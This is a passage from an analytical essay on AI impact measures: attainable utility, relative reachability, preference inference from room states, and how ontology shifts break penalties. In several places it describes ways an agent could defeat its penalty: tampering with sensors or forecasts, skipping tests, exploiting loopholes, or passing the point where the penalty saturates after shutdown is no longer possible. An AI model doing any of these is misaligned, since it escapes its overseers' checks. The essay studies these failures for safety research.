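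The measure could also miss gains in power, even if the functions score only images. If the agent seized enough control to choose among a million series of images instead of 1,024, its average best score would rise from 0.999 to 0.999999, a change of less than 0.001. Turner scales the penalty by the impact of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, so even a small change might be many times that impact. Functions with more structure, such as one that adds up the blue pixels at every step, could respond more strongly to added control.

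Whether arbitrary goals can be used to measure power therefore depends on what the agent's record contains, which someone has to decide. If it contains only observations, the measure depends on sensors that people installed, and the agent may be able to tamper with them. Turner lists this as one way to evade his penalty. The agent could build a device that works out which function the agent is maximising and displays whatever that function rewards. The agent's attainable utility would stay the same while it pursued its real task without restraint. He suggests penalising any action that doesn't help with the task, which he thinks would catch such tricks.

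Ricardo Meneghin, in a comment on TurnTrout's post, defended measures based on state. He argued that a useful agent won't represent the air it displaces, because the air doesn't affect its utility. But if people matter so much to its plans that it might need to kill them, he argued, its representation will give them a lot of weight, and designers will get a good impact measure without extra work. This is the strongest argument for a learned representation, but it applies only to things that affect the agent's plans, and the vase may not be one of them.

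### Painting a vase and breaking it

After further discussion with Shah, Krakovna worked out when the choice of representation stops affecting the score. In her example, an agent can leave a blue vase alone, paint it green or break it, and nobody cares about the vase's colour. The action is final, and the agent then receives the reward for the resulting state. The rewards for blue, green and broken are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

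If the agent does nothing, it gets the reward for blue, and if it paints the vase, it gets the reward for green. When the two rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the larger averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so they differ by 1/3 on average. Breaking the vase also scores 1/3, for the same reason, so no value of $\beta$ can make the agent avoid breaking the vase while leaving it free to paint the vase.

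If the only states are "intact" and "broken", a painted vase is still intact. Painting scores 0 and breaking scores 1/3.

The problem arises partly because the action is final. If the agent can repaint the vase at any time or break it later, painting it doesn't remove any of the agent's options. This supports Turner's point about the yellow wall. The table gives average scores for each version, ignoring the small loss from delay.

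| States that the rewards distinguish | Can the agent act again? | Score for painting | Score for breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, green, broken | No | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Intact, broken | No | 0 | 1/3 |
| Blue, green, broken | Yes | 0 | 1/4 |
| Intact, broken | Yes | 0 | 1/6 |

The score for breaking the vase depends on how many colours the description distinguishes, even when the agent can act again. With 98 colours the score would be 0.49, although distinguishing more colours doesn't make the vase more valuable.

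Air is harder to deal with than paint because nobody can put the molecules back. Suppose each of the three states comes in a million arrangements of air, each with its own random reward, and the agent can't predict or control which one it will get. Its expected reward in any state is an average over a million random numbers, which is almost 0.5. In the version where the action is final, painting and breaking both have a penalty of about 0.0003. A larger $\beta$ would raise both penalties equally. If the agent could predict the air exactly, both would go back to 1/3, and the penalty still wouldn't distinguish the harmless action from the harmful one.

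Krakovna's general statement covers every representation compatible with the *true reward*, the reward function that captures what people actually want. A representation is compatible if microstates with different true rewards always belong to different macrostates. An impact measure is representation-invariant if it gives the same score whichever compatible representation designers use. She excludes incompatible representations because one of them puts every microstate into a single macrostate, which makes impact always 0.

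She concludes that attainable utility measures are representation-invariant if and only if designers define them over the coarsest compatible representation, which for the vase is "intact" and "broken". Designers can carry a function that rewards an intact vase over to a finer description by giving blue and green vases the same reward, so the scores stay the same. But a function that prefers blue to green can't be expressed in the coarsest representation, so a measure that uses such a function will not give the same score in every compatible representation.

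Relative reachability in its usual form counts single macrostates, which is why the score for breaking a vase rose with the number of shard patterns. It becomes invariant if it also meets a further condition, which is to measure the reachability of sets of macrostates, such as "any state with a broken vase", taken from the coarsest compatible representation.

Taken literally, the word "coarsest" in the definition puts a room where the vase stands on a sound shelf in the same macrostate as a room where the shelf is about to collapse, because both have the same reward now. Any measure of what an agent can attain has to distinguish these rooms, because they lead to different futures. An agent's learned model could make that distinction by prediction, but it could not determine from prediction alone that blue and green are equally good.

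### How much of human values a measure needs

Krakovna's result conflicts with Turner's hope for a measure that is independent of both ontology and human values. To make the score independent of the description, designers need to know which differences people don't care about, which is information about human values. Turner already concedes part of this by requiring that an ontology be able to represent what people care about. But his condition only rules out descriptions that are too coarse, and the painted vase shows that a random reward function can also go wrong because a description is too fine.

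Krakovna doesn't mind much if a useful measure has to draw on human values, as long as designing it is easier than teaching an AI human values in general. Designers might choose reward functions that cover a broad sample of things people care about and rely on the agent to generalise to the rest. She also points to an algorithm that infers what people want from the state the world is in when the agent starts, without any further human input. If there is an intact vase on a table, for example, people have probably been taking care not to break it.

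Approximate values may also be good enough for a penalty. Matthew Barnett, commenting on TurnTrout's post, argued that an AI optimising a slightly wrong utility function might cause a catastrophe, but that slightly wrong functions in a penalty probably would not. An AI pursues an error in its goal as far as it can, whereas an error in the penalty only makes it preserve some options that nobody needed. Turner's gridworld agents, for instance, often kept the ability to pursue the correct reward even when that reward was not among their auxiliary functions.

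The vase example is less of a problem for Turner if the aim is only to prevent takeovers. Seizing control of a country would change what an agent could attain far more than painting a wall would, so designers might not need to distinguish painting a wall from breaking a vase. The penalty would then have to distinguish useful plans from catastrophic ones by the amount of power involved. Shah doubted that it could. He guessed that the measure Turner had in mind would block most interesting plans, including the useful ones, and that relaxing it enough to allow those would also allow catastrophic plans.

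## How much people must specify under each approach

For Krakovna, an impact measure is useful only if people can specify it more easily than they could teach an AI their values in general. Whether a design meets this condition depends on everything people must specify. Besides the variables, they must choose how much each variable counts, which effects to exempt, what baseline to use, how strong to make the penalty and how to tell whether it works. Some designs also need auxiliary rewards.

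The table gives these items for Armstrong and Levinstein's long list, the office robot that Zhang and colleagues designed, the attainable utility agent that Turner and colleagues trained in SafeLife, and an algorithm that uses the starting state to infer what people want. That algorithm, which Krakovna mentioned, comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019).

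| Item | Long list | Office robot | Attainable utility in SafeLife | Inference from the initial state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | People list millions or billions | People write the features | A network learns one number from images that people have simplified | People write the features |
| Weights | None in the published formula | None, because every locked feature is a firm limit | None, with one auxiliary reward | Learned |
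| Exclusions | People remove variables that depend directly on the AI being on, and name an event for each exempt effect | People mark some features as free and answer questions about others | None | Learned, as weights near zero |
| Baseline | People build a signal that can fail | The starting state | One step of doing nothing | None, but people estimate how long others have been acting there |
| Strength of the penalty | People tune it | None | People tune it | People tune the balance with the task reward |
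| Auxiliary rewards | None | None | Learned | None |
| Test of success | None published | Extra time in the worst case, against the best possible question | Green cells that the game's designers chose | A full reward function that the designers wrote for each small world |

"None" sometimes means that people have less to specify, as with the office robot's firm limits, and sometimes that something needed is missing. The SafeLife agent, for example, has no exemptions, so it is penalized even for the effects that make up its task.

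Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reactions each yield 10 tonnes of product, but one also produces 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other 5 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of $\beta$ per tonne of waste, the AI scores $10 - 2\beta$ with the toxic reaction and $10 - 5\beta$ with the harmless one. It chooses the toxic reaction for any $\beta$ between 0 and 5, and shuts the plant if $\beta$ is above 5. Only a separate weight for each substance solves this, and tonnage contains no information about toxicity. An unweighted measure also discourages benefits the AI discovers by chance, such as a free way to capture carbon dioxide.

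The baseline can take more work to specify than it seems. Where doing nothing is unsafe, as for a self-driving car in a bend, experts could write a safe policy to compare the agent with, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Designers who want to catch delayed effects must also decide what the agent does in the simulated future. If the simulated agent does nothing after each action, it can jump but can't prepare to land.

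The penalty strength, $\beta$, is hard to guess because it has to convert units of impact into units of reward and also express how far the designer distrusts the task reward. Designers could instead set a firm cap on impact, which for many problems gives the same behaviour as some value of $\beta$. People may find a cap easier to state than a penalty strength, though they still need to know what one unit of impact means.

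### Learning a penalty from many tasks

People can also train a penalty once and reuse it across jobs. Amodei and colleagues point out that side effects may be more similar across jobs than the jobs are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over furniture, and a robot that controls a factory should probably avoid hitting similar objects. Amodei and colleagues suggest training over many tasks with separate parameters for the task and for side effects. When the robot changes jobs, designers keep the side-effect parameters and retrain the others. If they have good evidence that the side-effect parameters were safe in one job, they may need less evidence for the next.

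A learned penalty saves people work because it can be reused on new tasks, but somebody still has to show the system which changes were bad during the original tasks, by penalising them or giving feedback. In a similar SafeLife experiment, a safe agent guided another agent through a different task, but the safe agent had learned from a side-effect signal that the game's designers wrote. A learned penalty would also depend on which tasks it was trained on. If they all took place indoors, the penalty might have no useful value for a trampled flower bed.

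### Inferring concerns from a room that people have arranged

Shah and colleagues found that a robot can learn what people want from the state of a room, with almost no effort on their part. By the time the robot arrives, people have usually been acting there for a while and have arranged the room to suit themselves. In the paper's example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot finds the vase intact and infers that Alice cares about it, because otherwise she would probably have broken it by now.

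A hypothetical example shows how much a robot can infer from an intact vase. Suppose Alice has crossed the room once, and three of the four shortest routes go through the vase. The vase is certain to survive if she cares about it, but has only a 1/4 chance of surviving if she doesn't. A robot that started with even odds should now be 80% sure that she cares. If the vase is still intact after five such crossings, the robot should be about 99.9% sure.

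The actual method handles many features at once. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features and looks for the weights that make the observed state most likely:

$$r(s) = \theta \cdot f(s), \qquad p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{h \to s_0} p(h \mid \theta)$$

Here $f(s)$ is the list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on a carpet, and $\theta$ is the list of their weights. $s_0$ is the state the robot finds, and the sum runs over every history $h$ that could have led to it. The method assumes that Alice nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random when the choice makes little difference. The robot then maximises a combination of the inferred reward and the reward Alice specified.

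Shah and colleagues compared this with two penalties in a set of gridworlds. One penalized any change in the features from their starting values, and the other was relative reachability. All three methods saved the vase, but their results differed in the other worlds.

In one world, a toy train runs round a track, and its position is a feature. The agent with the feature-change penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The other two agents left it alone. The inference method gave the train's position no weight, since no particular position helped explain what Alice had done.

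In another world, Alice has used one of two batteries to keep the train running, and the specified reward covers only reaching a door. Agents with either penalty let the train run down, because both penalties count using the last battery as a side effect. The agent with the inferred reward delivered the battery, but it also wrongly concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because a running train with one battery gone fits that explanation nearly as well.

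The inference failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. Both penalties kept the robot from breaking that vase. When the researchers no longer gave the robot Alice's starting point, it avoided the vase because it had to consider histories in which the vase was in her way.

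The method also requires an assumption about how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, the robot learns little. If it is too long, the robot still tends to learn correctly what not to do, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But the robot gets worse at learning what Alice wants done. If she has only two apples in her basket after 100 steps, for example, she seems to hardly care about apples. It isn't clear that the robot should learn such tasks at all, since it might then harvest apples instead of doing what Alice asked.

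Some preferences leave no trace in people's behaviour. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there, so their method would not infer that anyone wants it. A long list of variables that includes the composition of the air would cover it without any inference.

People still had to write the features and supply a complete model of how the world works. Without such a model, a robot can't tell what Alice arranged from what would have happened anyway. People have to write the features because one state contains too little information to learn them from. A neural network that could learn any reward from that state would probably assign 1 to the exact state the robot found and 0 to every other state, which fits the evidence perfectly but is useless.

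### Learning the features as well

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of features that people had written with the internal variables of an autoencoder. The autoencoder first trains on records of a simulated body moving about, much as the SafeLife autoencoder trained on images of random play. Inferring preferences then only requires finding weights for those variables.

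Large worlds have too many possible histories to add up, so the method, called Deep RLSP, samples them. It trains one model to guess what action came before a given state and another to guess the previous state. It then repeats three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from the observed state, and record which features appear.
2. Simulate forwards from the earliest state reached, using behaviour that is best for the current weights, and record the features again.
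3. Raise the weights of features that are commoner in the backward runs and lower those that are commoner in the forward runs.

For instance, if the current weights favour breaking the vase, the vase is broken in the forward runs but not in the backward runs, so the weight on broken vases falls.

The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies that balance, run or hop. They inferred a reward from a single state of a skilled agent, then trained a new agent on that reward. The table gives the average true reward over three runs. Feature matching, a simpler method, rewards the agent for reaching states whose learned features resemble those of the observed state. GAIL, an established imitation method, received one of the skilled agent's actions along with the states before and after it.

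| Task | Skilled agent | Deep RLSP | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, episode ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, a fall costs reward instead | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful on most tasks but performed far below expert level. Feature matching did better in four of the five rows, although the runs varied so much that the difference is clear only for running backwards. On these tasks, the learned features seem to account for much of the performance, and the simulated past added little. The full method was necessary for harder skills. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move forward, with occasional falls,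 and no simpler version did nearly as well.

People still specified some things through the data they supplied. Random movement never balances a pendulum, so the researchers added recordings of an expert balancing one. The backward simulation also needed a simulator, and it could run for only about 10 steps before errors accumulated, which left little history in which to find evidence about a vase.

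The vase tests did not use the learned features. Lindner and colleagues ran Deep RLSP on the earlier gridworlds with hand-written features, because a door there is only a location on the grid and has nothing that an autoencoder could pick out as important. With those features, the method solved every world that the exact version had solved. They suggest using the method with learned features to avoid side effects, but their experiments with learned features cover only skills. The state of a room also doesn't reveal everything about what people want. Bob's room may be messy because he is busy, and several people with different wishes may have shaped the same room.

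More recent robotics work also learns what people care about, but in the task rather than in side effects. In 2024, Peng, Bobu and colleagues argued that people may be unable to list in words everything that matters to them in a task, and proposed inferring it from changes in their behavior. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) has people name the qualities they care about and label recordings accordingly, then learns a separate reward for each quality. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used a sparse reward or a simple choice between two recordings. If "leaves the vase alone" can be one of those qualities, a person would supply the name and some labels and the system would learn the variable, but the person would still have to think of the vase.

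### Whether learned concerns make a measure unnecessary

Even if an AI can learn what people care about, an impact measure might be easier to specify or teach. In Arbital's entry on low impact, Yudkowsky argues that deciding which variables an AI must not disturb is as complicated as human values. A list of bad effects would also go out of date when the AI gained new abilities. But "have fewer side effects" might have a much simpler core, which people could state exactly or an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training.

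Simple candidates for that core have flaws. Amodei and colleagues consider penalizing empowerment, which measures the precision of an agent's control, not the size of its effects. A button that cuts off power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. If someone writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment even though it hardly affects the world. The penalty could also lead an agent to break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

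Yudkowsky is also unsure how a neutral measure could allow the good consequences of a task, such as people noticing that their cars are pink, without also permitting self-replicating paint. He considers allowing the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice, and few involve self-replicating paint. This rule works less well for an AI shutting down a nuclear plant, because people would want it to prevent any leak, even if most ways of shutting the plant down release some radiation.

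Krakovna told AXRP that she wasn't certain an impact measure that includes some human preferences would be easier to get than human preferences in general. She saw a possible advantage in keeping the measure separate, because a part of the reward that covers only impact is easier for people to interpret than a single learned reward that mixes everything.

An unsigned comment on LessWrong's copy of Arbital's entry goes further and argues that a good predictor of human judgement would make an explicit measure unnecessary. The agent would avoid changing any variable if it predicted that a person would call the change problematic. If it could learn which changes are big but not which are important, and 1% of big changes are important, it could give every big change a 1% chance of being important. It should then predict at least as well as an agent that people had taught to measure impact. The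 commenter adds that learning has a better track record than handwritten definitions, and that "low impact" seems unlikely to have a neat definition.

Yudkowsky, who apparently wrote the reply, accepts that the agent does not need an explicit list. He doubts that a limited AI would learn the category of everything to avoid well enough to apply it correctly in unfamiliar cases. A network can classify photographs well and still mistake a certain pattern of static for an object, and a planner that searches for permitted plans might similarly find one that the AI wrongly classes as permitted. If people understood what low impact is, they could check what the AI had learned.

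The planner's search is the strongest part of this reply, because the 1% argument concerns average accuracy. Suppose that 1% of possible plans are catastrophic and that the predictor wrongly passes one catastrophic plan in a thousand. Out of a million plans, it would approve ten catastrophic ones. Someone picking an approved plan at random would almost never choose one of the ten, but a planner will choose one if it earns the most reward. The planner would also search for loopholes in an explicit measure, but people could look for those first, which they can't easily do inside a trained predictor.

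The gridworlds suggest that both approaches are useful. Inferring preferences from the initial state kept the train running when the penalties would not, but the initial state gave no evidence about the distant vase, which the penalties protected. A penalty that doesn't depend on people's preferences is most useful where their behaviour gives no evidence of what they prefer.

### Asking people about the largest effects

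Designers can also leave the judgement to people and use the measure to choose what to ask them. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, especially when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. This resembles Arbital's proposal to show operators a plan's largest effects. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell Alice when her instructions conflict with what it has inferred about her, and ask what she wants. The office robot chooses its questions by how much time a wrong guess could add, rather than by the size of an effect.

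If the agent asks people about its effects, two rows of the table no longer apply. People don't have to choose $\beta$, because the measure only has to rank effects, and they don't have to write exemptions in advance, because they can approve each effect when it comes up. But they have to spend time on every plan.

People have limited time to check an AI's effects. In the exchange over the Arbital entry, the reply gives the example of ten people who can each make four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day, or 440 in total. If the catastrophic effect is 1,000th in the queue, it happens before anyone checks it unless the AI stops and waits.

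The robot in the room with the vase shows how easily that could happen. On the direct route it changes 600 cells of air and one vase. A measure that counts each change equally doesn't rank the vase above the air, and if the order is random, a day's 440 checks miss the vase about one time in four.

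## What happens when the agent's model of the world changes

The 600 cells of air that hide the vase come from one description of the room. An agent that keeps learning will probably replace its description, and a measure that designers tuned on twenty variables may end up being applied to billions. Researchers call a change in the variables themselves an ontology shift, and it can ruin a measure that passed every test. Scores over learned variables then tend to rise to their maximum, while scores over human-specified variables tend to fall to zero.

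### A penalty that no longer affects the choice

The simplest impact measure counts the variables that the agent causally affects. In Arbital's entry on low impact, Yudkowsky points out that every act affects everything at least slightly. Twitching a thumb, for example, very slightly changes its pull on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Someone who counted affected particles with a full knowledge of physics would therefore get the same total for every act.

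During training, an AI probably has a much smaller causal model, in which each action affects only a few things. Plans then differ in how much they affect, so the penalty steers the AI towards those with few side effects. Once the AI learns that each of its actions affects every particle it could ever influence, every plan gets the maximum penalty. This is the same saturation that the air caused in the robot's room, and the AI chooses as if it had no penalty.

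As an invented example of how the change happens, suppose a careful plan earns a reward of 8, a drastic plan earns 10, and each plan's penalty is 6 times the share of variables it affects.

| The AI's model | Share affected by careful plan | Share affected by drastic plan | Careful plan's total | Drastic plan's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 70% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Larger | 50% | 90% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
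| Larger still | 70% | 95% | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The AI switches to the drastic plan once the two shares are less than a third apart, well before the penalty fully saturates. A higher multiplier only delays the switch, because with the complete model the drastic plan is ahead by 2 at any multiplier.

The result also depends on how the measure treats doing nothing. If designers use an inaction baseline, doing nothing still scores 0, and with a multiplier above 10 the AI with the complete model stops working. This failure is safe, but the designers lose the AI's work. If they count effects without a baseline, doing nothing also gets the maximum score, because even deciding to stay idle switches transistors and moves electrons.

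Yudkowsky worries most that the AI might reach the critical point only after it has become too intelligent for people to shut it down. This could happen without the AI deceiving anyone, because the earlier tests correctly showed how it behaved with its earlier model.

A growing model can also make a penalty too strong. Yudkowsky recalls a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An AI clever enough to imagine those universes would spend all its effort on making them even less likely. A scenario with one chance in a billion and a penalty of a trillion adds 1,000 to the expected penalty, far more than the reward of 10 in the example. The scaling term in attainable utility preservation is also a denominator, so designers would need to keep it away from zero.

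### Small effects that grow

Designers can measure how far each variable moves instead of counting how many move. The thumb's pull on a distant atom then adds almost nothing. But in a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences soon become large ones. Suppose the difference an act makes to the movement of the air doubles every day. A difference of one millimetre grows to about 1,000 kilometres in 30 days, and a difference of one metre does so in 20. After that, the weather with the act is unrelated to the weather without it, and the difference stops growing.

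An AI that is going to change all the weather anyway loses nothing by choosing how it changes. Yudkowsky gives the examples of causing a hurricane in a convenient place and destroying a target with lightning. He adds that the AI could use its first task to set up a weather-control system, which would lower its later impact scores because its actions would no longer disturb the weather.

The usual fix is to count only the effects that the AI can foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for a different candidate, which decides the result. They argue that the breakfast should still count as low impact, since many minor events could have swung an election that close. If the AI estimates the candidate's chance of winning at 50% whatever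 it serves, the breakfast scores 0. If it rigs the count and expects the candidate to win with 99% probability, that scores 0.49. Naiff and Goel also favour measuring predictable impact. Their example is a person who lifts a finger and, by affecting the weather, delays a conception by a few seconds, so that a different child is born.

Yudkowsky objects that this confuses the world with the AI's knowledge of it. He asks whether an AI could release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The answer depends partly on which variables are used. Suppose the poison will kill about 100 people in a city of a million. If each variable represents whether a particular person survives, no variable's probability changes by more than about 0.0001. But the probability of a variable for whether at least 50 people die of poisoning would rise from almost 0 to almost 1.

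No choice of variables helps when the AI can't tell which way an effect will go. Suppose an AI wants to release a chemical into a lake, and the number of fish has a 50% chance of being above average next year. The chemical will push the number either above or below average, and the AI thinks these are equally likely. Its forecast stays at 50%, so the release gets a penalty of 0. If the AI tests the chemical first, it will learn the direction, and the release will get a penalty of 0.5 either way, so the AI has a reason to skip the test.

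The repair also gets weaker as the AI gets better at forecasting. An AI that could predict the weather a month ahead would foresee a different storm resulting from each window it opened, and each storm would count toward its measured impact. Saturation would then return, because only the poor forecasts had prevented it.

An AI could also interfere with its own forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but they don't find it fully reassuring. If the penalty in effect refers to the output of a particular box, the AI can alter the box, and sloppy definitions might let it get the same result by changing how it processes the inputs. Naiff and Goel think an AI has a stronger incentive to tamper with its model than with its reward signal, because a falsified model can help it pursue its goals in the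 real world, whereas a falsified reward only yields more reward.

### A distance that works for atoms, quarks and fields

The measure would survive an ontology shift if it could compare outcomes in any model. Yudkowsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that every model the AI might adopt comes with a distance between any two outcomes. The penalty for a policy $\pi_k$ is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert (o \mid \pi_0) - (o \mid \pi_k) \rVert\,\big]$$

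where $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing and $o$ is the outcome. If the AI thinks the world consists of atoms, the distance is how far the atoms move. If it comes to believe in quarks or quantum fields, the same rule has to give sensible answers about those. It should also work when the AI thinks only in terms of chess moves or small cubes of space, so that designers can check the behaviour early in development.

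Switching from a model of atoms to a model of quarks can reverse how an impact measure ranks the same two plans. Suppose one plan moves a tonne of hydrogen by a metre and another moves ten tonnes of iron by a metre. The hydrogen contains more than five times as many atoms as the iron, so a sum over atoms gives the hydrogen plan the larger impact. A hydrogen nucleus usually contains 3 quarks and an iron nucleus about 168, so a sum over quarks gives the iron plan about ten times the impact of the hydrogen plan. Designers could choose weights to prevent this reversal, but they would have to choose them before anyone knew what the next theory of physics would contain.

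Saturation returns if the agent's model uses quantum fields. Quantum physics represents the world as a wave spread over all possible arrangements, and an obvious way to compare two outcomes is to measure how much their waves overlap. Suppose an act changes each of 10,000 independent particles so slightly that the two versions of each particle overlap by 99%. The overlap for all the particles together is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$, so practically every act produces an outcome as far as possible from the baseline. Yudkowsky's rule would need to ignore this difference and recover something like the ordinary movement of particles.

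Armstrong and Levinstein looked for comparisons that avoid listing variables. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another, doesn't work because the AI's activation is certain in one distribution and impossible in the other, so the divergence can be infinite whatever the AI does. They also considered comparing general features of the two distributions, such as their averages and peaks, reasoning that a powerful AI would narrow the range of possible futures. But these features also depend on a distance between worlds, and the AI might heavily optimise the world while producing a distribution that looks ordinary.

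A more promising idea is to measure how hard the AI's influence is to detect. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace, they probably had very little impact. A perfect predictor with all the data about the world fifty years later might detect even the most careful AI, so a yes-or-no test wouldn't distinguish small impacts from large ones. Armstrong and Levinstein give the predictor a random share of the data and ask how large the share must be before the evidence favours one answer by about ten to one. An AI that had remade the world would be detectable from a tiny sample. This gives a graded score, but the AI has to estimate what a perfect predictor would conclude, and the paper doesn't work through an example.

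### Translating a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) translates a goal from the old model into the new one instead of looking for one distance that fits every model. In its example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything. Goals about the agent's own sensor readings would avoid this problem, because the readings don't change with the model. Turner's 2018 measure similarly scores histories of actions and observations. De Blanc rejects such goals because people care about the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

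His models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He looks for a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones and a second map, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$, in the opposite direction. Both may be uncertain, so that one new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the method chooses the two maps that minimise

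$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

where $D$ adds up Kullback-Leibler divergences. The first term is small if the agent can predict an action in the new model by translating its state into the old model, predicting there and translating the result back. The second is small if both models predict the same sensor readings, and the rest check the reverse direction. If the old utility function is $U$, the new one is $U(\phi(s))$, averaged where $\phi$ is uncertain.

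De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map from ten runs of a simple search. The last column, added here, applies the same map to a variable that an impact measure might use, the agent's distance from the left end.

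| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Old goal: right end | Steps from the left end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still wants to reach the right-hand end, but the variable no longer measures movement evenly. A step from place 1 to place 2 changes it by 1, and a step from place 2 to place 3 changes it by 0.5, although the two steps are physically alike. A penalty based on this variable would be twice as large for moving at the ends of the corridor as for moving in the middle.

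De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies. If the old model has 20 yes/no facts and the new one has 21, each map has about 2 trillion entries. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck at several inferior solutions. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same.

Some losses would remain even with unlimited computing power. The map can't carry over a distinction that the old model lacked, so a variable for "air is safe" won't account for an odourless gas that only the new model can detect, unless someone updates it. The method also compares only how states behave and what the sensors register. If the old model distinguished an original painting from a copy that no sensor could tell from it, a preference for the original might transfer to the copy.

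### Whether a fixed list does better

A list of 100 human-specified variables stays the same length when the agent's model of the world changes, which protects it from the simplest form of saturation. But the agent has to find each variable in its new model, and the old definitions may no longer apply. Yudkowsky mentions a measure that counts the movement of atoms and returns 0 as soon as the AI realises that there are only quarks. A loose definition, such as the wire for the stock exchange, may keep producing a number that no longer tracks anything people care about.

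If a listed variable loses its counterpart in the new model, the failure is harder to notice than saturation. The variable's score stays at zero, just as it would if the AI were leaving that part of the world alone. With saturation, a designer watching the scores will see them all rise together as learned variables multiply.

Better forecasting can also push the measured impact of a small act to its maximum, even when the list of variables is fixed. Air pressure in Dhaka is one of Armstrong and Levinstein's variables, and a weak forecaster gives it the same probabilities whether or not the AI acts. A perfect forecaster would know that one small act leads to high pressure on a certain day and that doing nothing leads to low pressure, so the difference in probability rises from 0 to 1. Designers could reduce this effect by choosing long-run averages, such as the night-time brightness at the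 South Pole, instead of daily readings.

The baseline must also remain valid when the agent's model of the world changes. Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact* says that the AI needs a good ontology and must locate in its world the chance event that could have erased its output. If it identifies the wrong event, it will compare its plans with the wrong world, even if its variables are good.

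As an agent's model improves, its variables may need less translation into human ones, if different minds tend to arrive at the same variables. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that the more capable an agent is, the more accurate a world model someone can extract from its behaviour. If the agent can pursue goals made of $n$ steps in sequence, the error in each extracted probability shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the limit on the error is ten times lower for 400 steps than for 4. The agent's predictions can therefore be recovered, but this result doesn't settle whether they are expressed in human variables or the agent's own. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of another agent's, provided that they agree about the observations. Roughly, the variable has to explain everything the observations have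 in common, and each observation has to reveal the variable on its own. The bias of a coin nearly meets both conditions if each observation is a long run of tosses. Whether a vase is precious to its owner probably doesn't, since most views of the vase reveal nothing about how much the owner values it. Training can't simply solve this problem, because, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues, a training objective can't depend directly on variables that the developers can't observe.

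Designers could also stop the model from changing. Naiff and Goel suggest teaching an AI what counts as impact only after it has a world model, for example by training a separate classifier on human ratings and leaving the model as it is. Turner and colleagues did something similar in SafeLife when they froze the network that estimated attainable utility. This works until someone retrains the model or the agent encounters something that the frozen part cannot represent. Naiff and Goel don't think every change in an impact score is a mistake. Someone who loses their religious faith will stop seeing private blasphemy as serious, and an agent may similarly learn that something it used to protect doesn't matter.

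### How well current agents foresee consequences

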